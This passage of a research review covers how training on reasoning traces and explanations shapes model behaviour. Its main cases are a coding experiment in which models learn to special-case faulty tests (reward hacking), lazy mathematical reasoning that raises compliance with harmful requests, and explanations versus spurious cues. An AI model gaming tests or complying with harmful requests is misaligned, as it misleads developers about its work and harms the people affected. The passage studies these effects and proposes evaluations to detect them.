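Without the instruction, special-casing rises from 4.4% to 11.0%, even though the model has become less likely to act on its aim. With the instruction, the same examples reduce special-casing from 25.0% to 11.0%.

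This would also explain the results with other models. When the researchers trained several OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions without the instruction, special-casing rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had special-cased often before training. A model that starts above the level in the data would move down towards it. Every model still special-cased more often after training without the instruction than after training with it.

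Turner concludes that developers need to consider both the reasoning and the outcomes their training reinforces. Outcome rewards raise the same concern, because they can reinforce a plan to cheat that the model didn't carry out. But this experiment used fine-tuning, and the researchers think removing an instruction in this way is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

### Objections to the coding experiment

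The biggest gap is that the researchers did not train a model on the honest programs alone. Without that comparison, it isn't certain that the reasoning caused the increase. Azarbal agreed with a reader of the post that this test would be valuable.

Another possibility is that the text carried hidden information about the instruction. In an experiment Anthropic describes, a model with a preference for owls wrote sequences of numbers. A filter removed anything that did not fit a strict number format, but a second model fine-tuned on the sequences still came to prefer owls more than it had before. Code and reasoning traces can pass on traits in the same way, so GPT-4o-mini's solutions might encourage special-casing through patterns that no reader would notice.

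Azarbal and colleagues expected such hidden patterns to have no effect on a different base model. Training without the instruction increased special-casing in every model they tried, so they conclude that hidden patterns can't be the whole explanation. They accept that such patterns may have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini itself, where it was strongest. A more direct test would have an unrelated model rewrite the reasoning while keeping the remarks about tests. If special-casing still rose, the visible content would be the more likely cause.

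The filter may also have changed the mix of problems. If some problems are hard to special-case, the model might discuss the tests and then write honest code because it had no easy alternative. Sampling ten solutions per problem reduces this bias, since the model will usually write at least one honest solution even for a problem it often special-cases.

Another reader disputed the claim that training and evaluation used the same distribution, because the researchers removed special-cased solutions from the training data but not from the evaluation. This objection fairly limits how general the claim is, but the filtering doesn't explain why the result depended on the instruction, since both versions used the same filtered solutions.

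The effect may not generalise, because the experiment used only 146 examples and one kind of programming task. The researchers found it again in a multiple-choice version, where the model picks either an honest program or a special-cased one. That version needs no judge, so hacks that a judge missed can't explain the result. In a related experiment, Anthropic trained models on documents that discuss reward hacking without demonstrating it. Most of the change in hacking came within about the first 59 million tokens, and Anthropic calls the large volume of text a key limitation. The coding experiment needed far less text, but its examples came from the same task the researchers tested the model on.

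### Lazy reasoning and harmful requests

Poor reasoning in mathematics can affect behaviour unrelated to mathematics. For *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite traces for GSM8K word problems in two ways. One set followed lazy patterns, such as seeking confirmation of a first guess without checking it, relying on familiar rules of thumb, or following only part of the instructions. The other set avoided them. The researchers state that the lazy patterns do not lead to wrong answers or contain harmful information.

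They fine-tuned eight models on each set and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. Compliance rose by an average of 14.9 percentage points after training on lazy traces and 1.8 points after training on the cleaned ones. Training on the cleaned traces reduced compliance in five of the eight models.

The averages combine very different results from individual models. Compliance in Qwen3-4B rose by 22.2 points with lazy traces and fell by 5.7 with cleaned ones. In Mixtral-8x7B it rose by 36.0 points with lazy traces and 29.2 with cleaned ones, so most of the increase had a cause other than the lazy patterns. OLMo2-1B barely changed with either set. Traces in the two sets were about the same length, so length is unlikely to explain the difference. The lazy patterns include settling for a partial or unexamined response, so training on them might teach a general way of responding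 to requests as well as a poor way of doing arithmetic.

### Explanations and misleading cues

Before these experiments, researchers had hoped that training on explanations would make models rely less on accidental patterns in their data. In the sentence pairs that e-SNLI uses, for example, the word "sleeping" appears unusually often in contradictions, and when two sentences share most of their words, the second often follows from the first. A model that learns these cues can do well on similar data without understanding the sentences.

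Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, fine-tuned six small models with and without human explanations placed after the answer. They tested the models on ordinary examples and on a "hard" subset where spurious cues point to the wrong answer. With 1,000 training pairs, explanations raised a GPT-2 model's accuracy by 1.1 points on the ordinary test and 3.6 on hard examples. With 10,000 pairs, they lowered a BART model's accuracy by 0.9 points on the ordinary test and 4.5 on hard examples. In general, explanations helped more when training data was scarce and when the model was among the larger ones in its family.

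The researchers also varied the explanations. The table shows how each kind changed the accuracy of a larger BART model, in percentage points, compared with training on 1,000 examples without explanations.

| Explanations | All test examples | Hard examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, matching | +1.1 | +2.0 |
| Sentence pairs, shuffled | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| Commonsense, why the right option is right | +2.2 | +2.2 |
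| Commonsense, why the others are wrong | −4.1 | −3.7 |
| Commonsense, both | −2.3 | −1.7 |

Shuffled explanations seem to have made the model depend more on cues, but the 2.5-point loss has a standard error of 1.6, so it could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger on another test, in which people had edited sentence pairs to change the right label. On that test, matching explanations raised accuracy by 1.8 points and shuffled ones lowered it by 2.1, with standard errors below 0.5. On a third test, which targets word overlap and similar cues, shuffled explanations did not lower accuracy.

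True explanations could also lower accuracy. For a question about where to get a dog, the explanation of why the other options were wrong included the fact that a rug is a floor covering, not a pet shop. Shortening these explanations did not prevent the drop in accuracy. Ross and colleagues suggest that these explanations helped less because they had less to do with the right answer.

Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, got more encouraging results by putting the explanation before the answer and using a much larger model, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They built training sets of 1,000 examples in which an irrelevant feature, such as text length, perfectly predicted the label. The test set lacked this pattern. They measured how much less accurate the model was than one trained on data without the cue.

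Explanations reduced this fall by between 1.2 and 15.4 points on four tasks. These figures compare the falls in accuracy, not the final accuracies. On e-SNLI, the cue lowered accuracy by 20.3 points without explanations and by 4.9 with them, a difference of 15.4. But the model with explanations had started 2.4 points lower, so its final accuracy was only 13.0 points higher. On the task with the 1.2-point reduction, the model with explanations ended slightly less accurate, at 91.7% against 91.9%.

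To test the effect of poor explanations, the researchers gave each example an explanation from another example with the same label. They used e-SNLI and CREAK, a dataset of factual claims labeled true or false. The table shows accuracy on the same test questions after training with and without a cue, averaged over three cues.

| Training explanations | CREAK, no cue | CREAK, cue | e-SNLI, no cue | e-SNLI, cue |
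|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 68.1% | 91.6% | 75.4% |
| Matching | 85.0% | 79.7% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| Mismatched | 86.2% | 72.6% | 90.0% | 76.6% |

When the training data contained a cue, models trained on mismatched explanations scored more than seven points lower than those trained on matching ones. Without a cue, the two groups did about equally well, so a developer who looked only at those scores might conclude that the content of the explanations didn't matter.

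Mismatched explanations still seemed better than none, with an average gain of 2.85 points compared with 10.25 for matching ones. Ludan and colleagues suggest that even irrelevant text may distract the model from the cue. On e-SNLI, however, the evidence that mismatched explanations help is weak. When the cue was based on verb tense, the model trained on them scored 80.2%. The model trained without explanations scored 85.8% in this comparison but 76.0% in the study's main results, so whether mismatched explanations helped or hurt depends on which figure is right.

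Keeping the label the same may also have made these explanations less harmful than fully shuffled ones, because they still resembled explanations for the right answer. On CREAK, explanations that GPT-3 wrote after seeing the correct label worked almost as well as human ones, with a gain of 8.3 points compared with 10.0. Nobody graded the GPT-3 explanations for correctness, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of wrong explanations.

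In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025) argue that explanations that don't support the answer lead small student models to learn accidental links between questions and answers. As a remedy, they train the student to answer from correct explanations and revise incorrect ones, and they weight each training example according to its loss.

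*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) reports how a judge scored a model's reasoning traces before and after reinforcement learning on questions about people's beliefs where an easy shortcut gave the answer. The score for logical consistency fell from 4.5 to 1.0 out of 10, while the score for "faithfulness", which here seems to mean not making up facts, rose from 3.2 to 9.8. Faithfulness rose because the model could take the answer straight from the shortcut without inventing facts. A developer who tracked only that score would have seen a large improvement and missed the drop in consistency.

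### Tests that would reveal these effects

An evaluation can reveal a bad habit only if it gives the model a chance to show it. For the coding model, this means giving it problems with faulty test cases and counting how many of its programs special-case them. The evaluation should include both ordinary requests and requests with the instruction used to collect the data, because the effect of training depended on whether that instruction was present.

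To test for misleading cues, the test set needs examples in which the cue points to the wrong answer. Researchers should report accuracy on those examples as well as how far it fell, because a small drop can mean that accuracy was already low. On a two-option task, a cue lowered the accuracy of a small version of GPT-3 by only 1.3 points when it had trained with explanations, compared with 29.9 points without them. But training with explanations had already cut its accuracy from 79.2% to 52.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

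Comparing models trained on identical answers with different explanations, or with none, also helps. The comparison needs to measure more than accuracy on the original task. Yan and colleagues found the effect of lazy mathematical reasoning by testing models on harmful requests, which a developer improving a model's arithmetic might have no reason to check.

Grading only the reasoning would miss other changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) separately scored the reasoning and answers of Qwen models on questions about self-interest. After fine-tuning on entirely harmful data, 22 of 335 replies had acceptable reasoning followed by a misaligned answer, while only 5 had the reverse. The classifier had been validated on answers, not reasoning, so these counts are rough, but they suggest that a model's answers can get worse while its reasoning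 still looks acceptable.
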